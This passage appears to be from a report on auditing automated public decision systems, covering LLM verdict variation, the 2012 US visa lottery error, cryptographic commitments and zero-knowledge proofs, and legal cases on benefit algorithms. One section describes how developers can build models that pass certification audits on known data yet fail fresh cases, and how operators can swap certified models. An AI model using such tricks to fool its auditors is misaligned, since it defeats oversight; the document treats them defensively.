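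Some verdicts will differ between runs even if the system hasn't changed. In the earlier example, two readings by the same model disagreed on about 11 of 500 files. If 12 verdicts change after an update, that could therefore be ordinary variation, but 60 changes would need an explanation. The auditor should also compare the results file by file. If an update corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 20 new ones, accuracy stays the same, but 40 households get a different decision.

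Testing a model on a frozen set of old claims can reveal changes in the model but not in the applicants. If a factory closes and hundreds of people start making a type of claim that isn't in the set, the model may handle those claims badly and still pass the test. To discover this, the auditor needs a random sample of recent claims.

Systems that keep learning from new cases are harder to audit because they may change every night. Two households in the same circumstances would then face different rules if they applied a week apart, as happened when an official quietly lowered the income limit in June. If the city saves each night's model and records which one made each decision, an auditor can reproduce the decisions, but the households will still have been treated differently.

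A learning method can technically meet the requirement that the policy be settled in advance, since the city might argue that the method is the announced policy and applies to everyone. But nobody could say beforehand what the policy would require of any applicant, and applicants could influence it by submitting many similar claims. The city would do better to let the system learn in the background and put a new version into use only on announced dates, after it has passed the frozen test and a check on recent claims.

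### Can a varying system be procedurally regular?

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that engineers don't have to make every run of a language model identical, as long as the runs don't differ in ways that are relevant to the process. If a model words its summary of a payslip differently each time but always reports an income of 1,900, the variation is harmless. Kroll and colleagues' guarantees allow chance even in the decision itself, as in an announced and properly run draw for the grants.

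*Bias in the Tails* (2026) takes the stricter view. It studied AI-written résumé summaries and found that changing only the applicant's name altered some scores, mostly at the extremes, even where differences between groups had disappeared. Drawing on Creel and Hellman, it argues that systematic arbitrary variation linked to a protected trait undermines a procedure's legitimacy, whatever its direction. It adds that even a modest rate of changed results could affect many people in a large organisation, and that the records would not show why.

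The 35 mixed files fail on either view, because the variation changed the decision and the city never said it would decide by lottery. The ordinance promises a decision about hardship, and a household in hardship that has a 30% chance of refusal hasn't received what was promised. That is true even if the model is more consistent than caseworkers, who may also vary. The city could check by giving the same 500 files to two caseworkers separately. If they disagree on 60 files, the model is probably an improvement.

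The city can fix this without making the model perfectly stable. It could announce that the model will read every file five times, that a unanimous verdict will stand, and that a caseworker will decide the rest. A few unstable files would still get five matching verdicts, so the city should publish its estimate of how many.

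## Building systems that can prove they followed the rule

An auditor who recomputes past decisions has to trust that the operator kept honest records and handed over the right ones, and everyone else has to trust the auditor. An operator can reduce the need for both kinds of trust by designing its system to produce evidence that outsiders can check as it runs. Kroll and colleagues worked out how to do this for the US diversity visa lottery, which millions of people enter with no way to tell whether the draw is fair.

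### The diversity visa lottery and the 2012 draw

The lottery offers up to 55,000 permanent residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. More than 19 million people entered the draw for 2012. The State Department selects about 100,000 entrants because winning only gives them the right to apply for a visa, and roughly half never receive one.

*Smirnov v. Clinton* (2011), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the three steps that the regulations require. A computer numbers the entries in each region, puts the numbers in random order, and selects entries from the top of the reordered list. For the 2012 lottery, which the department ran in 2011, a new program shuffled the entries correctly but then selected them by their original numbers. Those numbers roughly followed the order of arrival, so 98% of the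 winners had entered on the first two days of a 30-day period. With random selection, the figure would have been about 7% if people had entered at an even rate.

The department learned of the problem from public comments after it posted the results in May 2011. By then 22,316 people had looked up their entries and found they had won. Some had quit their jobs or sold land. The department cancelled the results and held a new draw. The court refused to make it honour the first one because the law required, above all, a random selection. According to Nextgov's *Visa Lottery Halted by Computer Glitch* (2011), the department said it had no evidence that anyone had caused the error on purpose.

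The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) blamed poor testing. For years the department had shuffled the entries with a commercial statistics program. In November 2010 it asked a contractor for a replacement, which the contractor wrote, tested and installed alone, without the department's independent testing team. The company that ran the old program didn't know about the new one and was preparing to run the draw as usual. The contractor tested whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, and the faulty program passed both tests.

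### Why publishing the code would not have settled doubts

A careful reader of the 2012 code might well have spotted the mistake. But many entrants suspect instead that the US government picks people it likes. Kroll and colleagues point out that this suspicion can endanger the winners, since people at home may conclude that they won by secretly helping the United States.

Publishing the code can't resolve that suspicion. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners and could not check the official list. The department also can't publish the entries, because many people don't want it known that they applied. It could publish anonymous record numbers instead, but then an official could assign the winning numbers to favoured people after the draw.

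The redesign by Kroll and colleagues keeps the entries secret. In outline, it works like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program, a short code that fixes the program without revealing it.
2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to the complete list of entries.
3. Several independent sources supply random values, and the department combines them into a seed.
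4. The department runs the program on the entries, using the seed for every random choice.
5. It publishes the results, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program produced them from the committed entries and the seed.

The department has to finish the first two steps before anyone can know the seed. Otherwise, it could adjust the program or the list to get the outcome it wants.

### A small commitment, worked through

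Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. A commitment must be hiding, which means nobody can work out the contents from it, and binding, which means whoever made it can't later open it to reveal different contents.

Suppose the city runs an extra identity check on any housing-grant applicant who has moved at least four times in five years. It wants to keep the number 4 secret, so that fraudsters can't stay just below it, but also wants to be able to show later that it never changed the number. The city picks a random key, in this case 7, and calculates:

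2⁴ × 3⁷ = 34,992

It divides the answer by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 9. A year later the city reveals the 4 and the 7, and anyone can repeat the calculation and get 9.

Until then, nobody can learn anything about the threshold from the 9, because every threshold from 0 to 10 would give the same remainder with some key. For example, a threshold of 6 and a key of 4 give 2⁶ × 3⁴ = 5,184, which also leaves 9. The example therefore hides the threshold but does not bind the city to it, since the city could easily find the second pair and claim that its threshold had always been 6. Real systems replace 23 with a number hundreds of digits long and choose the other numbers carefully. A second pair still exists, but nobody knows a practical way to find it.

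To commit to a whole file, programmers usually use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a comma. They still need a random key, because otherwise a neighbour could calculate the code for every income from 0 to 5,000 and see which one matched the household's code.

A commitment doesn't show that its contents make sense. The city could commit to gibberish, or claim to have lost the key when a court asks for it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the contents were unfavorable to the city, much as American courts may do when someone destroys evidence.

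### Choosing the seed

Anyone who controls the seed controls who wins, so Kroll and colleagues recommend combining values from several sources. Suppose the city, a charity and a newspaper each choose a number from 0 to 99, add the three numbers and keep the last two digits. If they choose 37, 58 and 81, the total is 176 and the seed is 76. Even if only the charity chooses at random, every seed from 0 to 99 is equally likely, as long as nobody chooses after seeing the charity's number.

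To ensure this, all three publish commitments first and open them afterwards. That leaves one loophole, because the last party to open can work out the seed before revealing its number, and refuse to reveal it if it dislikes the result. Adding a dice roll at a public ceremony after everyone has opened could close the loophole.

Any single source of random numbers can fail or lose people's trust. An employee of an American lottery association was convicted of installing software on the machine that made its random draws and using it to buy winning tickets. The US standards agency NIST publishes fresh random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the National Security Agency had very likely put a back door into a different random-number method that NIST had approved. Someone could also rig a draw that uses ping-pong balls by chilling a few in a freezer and picking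 them out by touch.

### How a proof can hide what it proves

The department makes separate cryptographic commitments to the program, the inputs and the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that running that program on those inputs gives that result. If someone challenges the result, a court can still order the department to open the commitments.

To make such a proof, software first rewrites the program as equations. If the rule is that income must be under 2,000 and a household has an income of 1,900, the city subtracts the income from 1,999 and writes the result, 99, as eleven binary digits, 00001100011. Each digit *b* has to satisfy *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Eleven such digits always represent a number from 0 to 2,047, so if the equations hold, the income can't be more than 1,999. For an income of 2,050, the difference would be −51, which the digits can't represent.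 The city proves that the equations hold for the numbers inside its commitments, without revealing the income.

A full program may produce millions of equations. As Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, modern proof systems encode the steps of the calculation as a polynomial, which a checker tests at only a few points. This works because two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a point at random from more than 10⁷⁵ possibilities, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one at that point is less than one in 10⁶⁹. The proof system also mixes in random terms so that the tested values reveal no private information.

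### Tricks the design stops, and tricks it doesn't

In the city's draw for 100 grants among 800 qualifying households, the deputy director kept rerunning the program until a cousin won. If outsiders set the random seed, every rerun gives the same winners.

Reordering the files is harder to notice. An official who knows that the seed will make the twelfth file on the list a winner can move a cousin's file to twelfth place. Kroll and colleagues suggest making the operator commit to the order before anyone chooses the seed.

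An official can defeat this design by inventing applicants. Suppose the official adds 100 fictitious households to the 800 real ones. On average, the fictitious households win about 11 of the 100 grants, which the official can give to anyone. Each real household's chance falls from 12.5% to 11.1%, a change nobody would notice. The draw is still random and the proof is still valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to voting systems that deal with it.

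The city could give each applicant a receipt that lets them confirm their entry is on the committed list. That would reveal missing entries but not extra ones, so an auditor could also pick entries at random and try to find the people behind them. With 100 fictitious entries among 900, checking 40 would expose at least one about 99% of the time. The same check would almost certainly miss one fictitious entry among 19 million. USAHello's *Diversity Visa (DV) Lottery* reports that most future visa lottery applicants will have to upload a passport scan and pay a $1 fee. These requirements should discourage outsiders from inventing people, but probably not an official who can copy old scans.

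Officials can also interfere after the draw. The State Department (2017) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff remove duplicate and non-qualifying entries from the selected group before announcing the winners. If the proof covered only the draw, an official could remove a genuine winner by calling the entry a duplicate. The department could prevent this by removing duplicates before it commits to the list, or by including the removal rule in the committed program.

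The announcement itself may be wrong. In its *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026*, the State Department asked British entrants to check their results again because it might have misreported a small number of them. Entrants could have detected such a mistake themselves if each had received a proof of their own result.

### Software verification

The redesign would not have prevented the 2012 lottery's failure. The department could have committed to the faulty program, run it exactly as written and published a valid proof that early entrants had won. Kroll and colleagues therefore say an oversight body should also check that the committed code carries out the policy in the statute.

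Software verification can help with that check by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property whatever the input, whereas a zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular program gave a particular result. For the housing grant, the auditor might want to confirm that income in earlier months never affects the decision. There are too many possible income histories to test, but a proof that the decision depends only on the final month covers them all.

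Programmers can prove such properties by annotating existing code with logical statements, or by using tools that produce the code and its proof together. For some programs, a computer can search every possible case for a counterexample. Airbus uses verification for flight software, and researchers have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that completely verifying a program was expensive, but they expected the cost to fall sharply.

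Verification can only show that the code matches its specification. The visa lottery's contractor tested only for correct regional limits and totals. Even if it had proved those two properties mathematically, the program would still have chosen the early entrants. To catch the error, someone would have had to think to specify that the winners must come from the top of the shuffled list.

### How far proofs now reach for machine learning

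Nobody can check a learned model against a written rule when no such rule exists, but an operator can still commit to the model and prove that it produced a given output. This would let the city show that it had used the same hardship model on every household's claim.

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed the proofs on an Apple workstation with 48 GB of memory. The smallest model they tested had 110 parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Proving one of its outputs took 0.6 seconds, and checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. Calculating the output without a proof took less than five millionths of a second, so proving it took more than 100,000 times as long.

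They also tested image-recognition models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took about 7.8 seconds. The times were similar because the software padded all five models to the same size. They also ran each model only once, so these figures are weak evidence of how proving time grows with model size.

An operator can use a larger model if it proves only some of the outputs. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) used this approach to show that a model with 42.5 million parameters treated groups equally. The proofs took an average of 9.7 seconds per query, but customers waited only 0.23 seconds because the company made the proofs later. With an earlier method, customers waited about four minutes for a model with just 130 parameters.

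A proof about a hidden model is of little use unless it is tied to a commitment, because the operator could have used any model. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found that making this link took more than 90% of the proving time for some larger models. Their method cut the overhead for one image model from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

Operators can also prove claims about how they trained a model. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) studied the promise that nobody can use a model to identify the people in its training data. They showed that a dishonest developer can break this promise in a way no outside test will detect, so an auditor has to check the training itself. For a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, the check took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method.

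| Work | Model | What the operator proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | 110 parameters | One output | 0.6 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | 7,800 parameters | One output | 0.7 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters | One output | 7.8 seconds |
| Franzese and colleagues | 42.5 million parameters | Equal treatment of groups, from a sample of outputs | 9.7 seconds per query on average |
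| Bell and colleagues | A simple digit-recognition model | Training kept a privacy promise | 3 hours in total |

Language models are much larger. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system, Priveri, that took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token explanation would take nearly two hours. Priveri hides test inputs among the real ones to catch cheating, rather than providing a full proof, and it keeps data private only if the organisations running it don't collude.

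Most proof systems also work with a rounded copy of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that rounding can change values by up to one part in a thousand. If the hardship model gives a household a score of 0.5002 and the cutoff is 0.5, the rounded copy might give it 0.4998. The proof would correctly show that the copy refused the household, although the original model approved it. The city can avoid this by using the rounded copy to make the decisions.

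### Proving a whole pipeline

An output can follow correctly from a model that the developer trained on the wrong data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, proposed proofs for every stage: checking the original data, preparing it, training the model, evaluating it, using it, and removing data on request.

The proofs for each stage have to be linked. If the city proves that it cleaned one set of files and trained a model on another, both proofs can be valid without showing whether the model learned from clean data. The commitment to the output of each stage therefore has to match the commitment to the input of the next. Balan and colleagues knew of no complete implementation in 2025 and found that existing systems could not fully verify data preparation. This gap is serious because people make many consequential choices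 at that stage, such as which old cases to leave out.

### Spot checks, trusted hardware and signed logs

An operator with millions of decisions can save money by proving only a random share of them. It first records every input and output in a log that it can't alter unnoticed, and only then does someone choose which decisions it must prove. If α is the share chosen, the average cost per decision is:

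α × cost with a proof + (1 − α) × cost without one

Scaramuzza and colleagues found that, for their smallest model, proving one decision in a thousand cut the average time by a factor of roughly 400, from about 0.6 seconds to 1.5 milliseconds.

Proving only a random sample of decisions saves work but makes small frauds easier to get away with. Suppose an operator secretly uses a different model for 100 people. If it has to prove one decision in ten, it will almost certainly be caught. If it has to prove one in a thousand, it has about a 90% chance of escaping. If it uses a different model for only one person, such as an official's relative, it has a 90% chance of escaping even when it has to prove one decision in ten.

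Trusted hardware slows a program down much less than full proofs do. A special chip runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. In older tests on image models, cited by Scaramuzza and colleagues, this took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as running the models normally. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could let an operator read secret data or fake results.

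In a signed log, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry. If the operator regularly publishes the latest code, it can't rewrite a decision from March without changing every later code, and anyone who saved one of those codes can detect the change. But this doesn't prove that the March entry was correct when the operator wrote it.

| Method | What it can show | What people have to trust | Extra cost |
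|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, recomputed by an auditor | The recorded inputs lead to the recorded result | The operator's records and the auditor | Very low |
| Signed log | Nobody has changed the records since the operator published the code | That the original entries were true | Very low |
| Spot-check proofs | The committed program made the sampled decisions | The cryptography and the random choice of sample | Low to moderate |
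| Trusted hardware | The named program ran on the chip | The chip's manufacturer | Up to about twice the running time |
| A proof for every decision | The committed program made every decision | The cryptography | About 100,000 times the running time for a very small model |

The signed log and the ordinary records work well together, because recomputation can catch wrong results and the log can catch later tampering.

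### Certificates that don't match the system in use

A certificate may be valid for a model that nobody is using. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. A lender could produce proofs about an approved model whenever an auditor asks, while a different model decides real applications. Kroll and colleagues describe something similar in American elections, where officials in many places used uncertified updates to voting software because they wanted new features or repairs. To close the gap, the operator has to provide proofs with its real decisions, or use trusted hardware or a public log to show which model is running.

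Even if the operator uses the certified model, the certificate can be misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model that does well on that data and badly on other data. One of their models passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of fresh cases of the same kind. The proof was sound because the model did score that high on the auditor's data.

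Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification methods and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the published descriptions weren't detailed enough to be sure, but they suggested using public data for the audit, which would make the methods vulnerable. The problem is serious because auditors often use public test sets or show their data to the company they are auditing.

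As with the visa lottery's seed, the remedy depends on the order of events. The developer commits to the model, and the auditor then tests it on data that wasn't used to build it. If the developer has seen much of that data, the auditor can't use it again. For the housing grant, each audit therefore needs a new sample of hardship claims, which costs more than keeping one set for years because a panel has to decide every new claim.

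### What no proof covers

A proof that a system followed its rule does not show that the inputs it received were true. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the visa lottery at 11 embassies and consulates in 2007. Officers at six said that widespread fake documents made it hard to confirm who applicants were. At five, most entrants relied on paid agents, and some agents in Bangladesh intercepted applicants' papers and demanded up to $20,000 for them, which a proof that the draw was run correctly would not have prevented.

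A proof also cannot make a rule fair or lawful. If the city committed to the program that averages income over twelve months, it could prove that it followed the program exactly when it refused the household that lost a job. The household would have more reliable evidence of what the program did, but it would still not get its money.

Many important decisions are made outside the system. A proof about the diversity visa draw, for example, would not have covered two decisions by the State Department. The department stopped issuing diversity visas in December 2025, and a court order ended the pause in August 2026, according to its *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance* (2026). The department also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. A court ordered it to do so by 1 November, but an appeals court put that order on hold on 29 October, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Green Card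 Update*. The appeals court said that the department had given no explanation and was "effectively canceling" the program.

### When a proof is worth the cost

Computing time need not keep the city from producing these proofs. The grant rule is simpler than the smallest model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested, and even at 0.6 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 decisions would take less than two hours on one workstation. Hiring specialists to turn the program into equations and check that the equations are correct would cost more, and they would have to redo that work whenever the rule changes.

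For that money, the city would learn little that it couldn't learn from an ordinary audit. The income rule is public, and an auditor with access to the files can recompute every decision in seconds and check a few hundred against the original payslips. The payslip check matters more, because the proof would still hold if the program had used an income figure misread from a bank statement.

Commitments and independently chosen seeds take almost no effort and protect against tampering that an auditor can't reconstruct later. If the deputy director reruns the draw and deletes the earlier results, an auditor can't recover them by sampling. The city should therefore commit to its program and list of applicants before every draw, even if it never makes a zero-knowledge proof.

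Full proofs make more sense if the rule or data must stay secret and people have good reason to distrust anyone who could inspect them. The visa lottery is one such case, since an entrant who suspects the US government may not trust a US government auditor either. Secret surveillance is another possible use. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which American judges, police and technology companies would publish commitments to sealed surveillance orders and prove that they had followed the rules, without alerting the people under investigation. The researchers found that it could run efficiently at the scale of the federal courts.

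The hardship model's decisions matter a great deal to applicants, but proofs for a large language model are still too slow, and if the city rents the model, only the provider could make them. For now, the city would do better to run a model it can keep a copy of, record every decision in a signed log, and let an independent auditor rerun a random sample of them.

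## From findings to correction

After an auditor finds that the housing-grant program averages income over twelve months, the household that lost a job still has no grant, and the program will still reject similar households. The auditor has to describe the fault precisely enough for the city to act. The city then has to pay the households it wrongly refused, repair the program and show that the repair worked. If the city won't do this, the applicants need someone with the power to compel it.

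### Writing a finding

Suppose the auditor has compared a random sample of 400 of the original program's 10,000 decisions with the applicants' payslips. A usable finding would look like this:

| Part | Housing-grant finding |
|---|---|
| Promise | The leaflet promises the grant to any household whose income in the month of application is under 2,000. Reading used: before tax |
| Evidence | The program wrongly refused 24 of the 400 households and wrongly paid 10. The city's copy of the report lists the case numbers |
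| Cause | The income module averages twelve months. All 34 results become correct when it uses only the month of application. The city's contract asked for "average monthly income" |
| People affected | About 600 wrong refusals in 10,000 decisions (95% range: 410 to 880) and about 250 wrong grants (140 to 450) |
| What the audit could not see | Households that gave up before applying, and wages that appear on no payslip |

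If the auditor had written only that the program was "unreliable", the city wouldn't have known what to change or whom to pay. If each grant is worth 1,200, the city probably owes between about 490,000 and 1,060,000. That range lets it set money aside before it has an exact count.

The last row can determine how other people use an audit. In two American criminal cases that Jin and colleagues mention, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded results from DNA-analysis software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. The judges could do this because the laboratories had established such a range. The five audit reports that Jin and colleagues studied avoided describing errors as failures and omitted details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

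The auditor should show the city a draft, correct any factual mistakes and print the city's reply. The city shouldn't be able to edit the conclusions.

### The order of correction

The city should then work through five steps:

1. Stop the faulty step.
2. Recompute every affected case.
3. Notify people and pay them.
4. Repair the cause.
5. Retest.

The city can stop the faulty step without shutting down the program. It can keep accepting applications and have a caseworker do the income test, which only requires checking a payslip. Before anyone edits the code, the city should save a copy of the software, its settings and its records, because a repair could overwrite evidence needed for the next step in the correction. Delay in stopping a faulty step prolongs the harm. Australia's employment department took about ten months to pause its unlawful cancellations after lawyers noticed the problem.

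The sample identifies only 24 households that are owed money. If the true number is 600, paying those 24 would leave 576 unidentified and unpaid. So the city has to rerun all 10,000 decisions. It can do this with the auditor's independent version of the rule, without waiting for the contractor to repair the program.

Suppose the rerun finds 640 wrong refusals and 230 wrong grants. Thirty of the refused households have already won on appeal, so the city owes 1,200 to each of the other 610, or 732,000 in total. These figures are exact only if the recorded incomes are right. If the program had misread one bank's statements, the city would have to reread the original statements before rerunning anything.

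The city should write to each of the 610 households, explain the mistake and pay them without asking them to apply again. Some will have moved, so it should also report how many it couldn't reach.

Paying the missing grant may not make up for the harm. Raji and colleagues describe a case in which a tenant-screening tool wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. He lost a chance at low-income housing and lived in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. The city's letter should therefore explain how to claim for further losses, such as an eviction that the grant would have prevented.

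The 230 households that received money by mistake answered the city's questions honestly and have probably spent it. The city has good reason to let them keep it if the law allows. If the city must recover the money, a person should check each case and hear from the household first. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt both harmed people by demanding money automatically.

To repair the cause, the city has to correct the contract and the traceability table as well as the code. Otherwise the next contractor may read "average monthly income" and introduce the same fault.

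The auditor then runs the repaired program on all 10,000 old files and compares the results with those of the independent version. The two should agree every time. Next, the auditor checks a random sample of new decisions, because repairs can introduce faults, as one did in the Australian system.

### South Africa's courts and the Social Relief of Distress grant

A court can order corrections that an auditor can only recommend. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults who have less than R624 a month to live on. About 8 million people receive it. Every month, software looks for applicants in government databases, such as tax and unemployment-insurance records, and checks how much money has entered their bank accounts. Deposits above R624 lead to a refusal.

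Two campaigning organisations challenged the system. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The regulations excluded people with enough "income" or "financial support", and the social security agency counted every deposit as one or the other. But a deposit may be a loan or money held for someone else, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Twala held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. The agency, like the housing-grant contractor, had automated a different rule from the one in force.

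Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, so the software could refuse people because of jobs they no longer had. The agency had argued that applicants should keep their own records up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government.

The agency also failed to pay between 10% and 15% of successful applicants each month. An auditor could report this breach without deciding what "income" means, because the agency had approved these people.

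Twala declared both kinds of check invalid, along with the rules that required applicants to apply online and barred new evidence on appeal. He let the agency keep asking applicants about gifts, since it can do so without counting them as income. He gave the agency four months to produce a plan for fixing late payments, although the government had wanted about two years for its reforms. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. That order concerns how generous the rule is, not whether the agency followed it.

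The order did not require the agency to recompute past refusals. Even if the order is upheld on appeal, people whom the software wrongly refused in 2022 or 2023 may get nothing for those months.

Nobody has published a count of wrongful refusals. The campaigners told the High Court that 35% of eligible applicants were wrongly rejected, citing a 2021 report by a university research unit. The unit inferred this figure from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, so it is much weaker evidence than a check of individual refusals. When the case went to appeal, the campaigners put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of applicants' own appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges*). The 99% figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Applicants couldn't submit new evidence, so an appeal could hardly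 correct an outdated record, and nearly all appeals would fail even if many were justified.

Twala (2025) gave the government leave to appeal that March, and Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the ruling is suspended in the meantime. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, for the agency, acknowledged that outdated databases could exclude people wrongly, but said that those people could appeal. He also said that bringing human staff into the process for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis".

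The scale makes this difficult, but it doesn't justify refusing people on data the agency knows to be old. The agency could keep approving people automatically and let anyone it refuses send in proof. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly. That argument holds whatever the income limit should be.

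The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* (GroundUp, 2026) reports that the government has also asked for at least 12 months to respond if it loses. If it gets that time, the checks could continue until about three years after the High Court declared them invalid.

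### The Federal Trade Commission and false accuracy claims

A company that advertises a false accuracy figure may be deceiving its customers, even if no law requires the product to be accurate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such deception. One of its cases concerned Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

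The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool was built to classify only academic writing. The vendor of the hardship model could blame a different mix of letters, but a vendor that makes a claim about "all types of text" can't use a similar excuse.

The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The FTC's summary mentions no refunds and no duty to improve the detector, so the company could comply by dropping its accuracy figure. The emails go to customers, not to students or writers whose work the tool may have wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

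The FTC has obtained money in other cases. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

The agency's priorities have since changed. A commentary on Mondaq concludes that it appears to have largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. In July 2026 the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving people if it steers a system's output away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. Inside Privacy (2026) contrasts this with the FTC's earlier focus on false claims about capabilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the proposal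 withdrawn. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

Auditing against the proposal would also be harder, because consumers' expectations are not written down and may differ, whereas Workado published a number that anyone could test. But the FTC adds that a company may avoid deception by truthfully describing its model's aims. That description would give auditors a promise to check.

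### The Netherlands Court of Audit

Public auditors can examine systems that outsiders cannot see. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which reviews how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* in 2022. The court assessed each algorithm's governance, data and model, privacy, security and ethics. Three of the nine met all its basic requirements.

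The police used software to predict where and when crime was likely, but did not check it for bias. The National Office for Identity Data used a supplier's software to judge the quality of passport photographs, but could not verify for itself that the judgments were correct. The second failure is closer to what a procedural regularity audit examines, because the office couldn't tell whether the software was doing its intended job.

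The review concentrated on whether agencies had their algorithms under control. Passing or failing did not establish whether an agency had made wrong decisions. To find the people affected by any wrong decisions, someone would have had to recompute them.

The Court of Audit can obtain information from ministries and report to Parliament, but it can't order a ministry to repair software or pay anyone. Its later work suggests that the lessons spread slowly. In 2024 it surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. Without a complete list, neither Parliament nor an outside auditor can tell which systems most need checking.

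### Canadian and European duties to keep evidence

Audits depend on records, so a duty to keep records matters as much as a duty to be audited. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including simple programs that follow written rules. Before using such a system, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

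Two of the directive's requirements are especially useful to auditors. Departments must monitor results for compliance with the legislation behind the programme. They must also keep the right to inspect and test a supplier's software, and to let outside auditors do so. If the Houston school district had secured such a right, SAS could not have used trade secrecy to stop auditors from examining its teacher scores.

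The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply. But the directive is an internal policy, not a statute, and the government largely polices itself. It doesn't bind provinces or cities, so a Canadian city could run the housing grant without following it.

The European Union's AI Act is a statute and covers private companies too. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain that it requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring and policing. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. An auditor can then test the stated figure, and the provider will find it harder to claim afterwards that it meant something else.

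An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act won't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would probably apply to the hardship model but not to the program that tests income, even though that program wrongly refused 640 households. It probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging either.

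The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is also short, at six months unless another law requires more. Australia's unlawful cancellations went on for about 17 months before lawyers noticed them. An agency that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted the logs from about the first 11 months, and could have struggled to find the people it owed. For the housing grant, the city should keep decision records for at least as long as a household can claim the money.

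### How audits fail

Some audits test too little. The drafters of the DNA-software standard that Jin and colleagues studied wanted laboratories to test how analysts and software work together. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and that estimate strongly affects the result. But the audits mostly measured the software alone, partly because the standard told laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, was deliberately written to be narrow.

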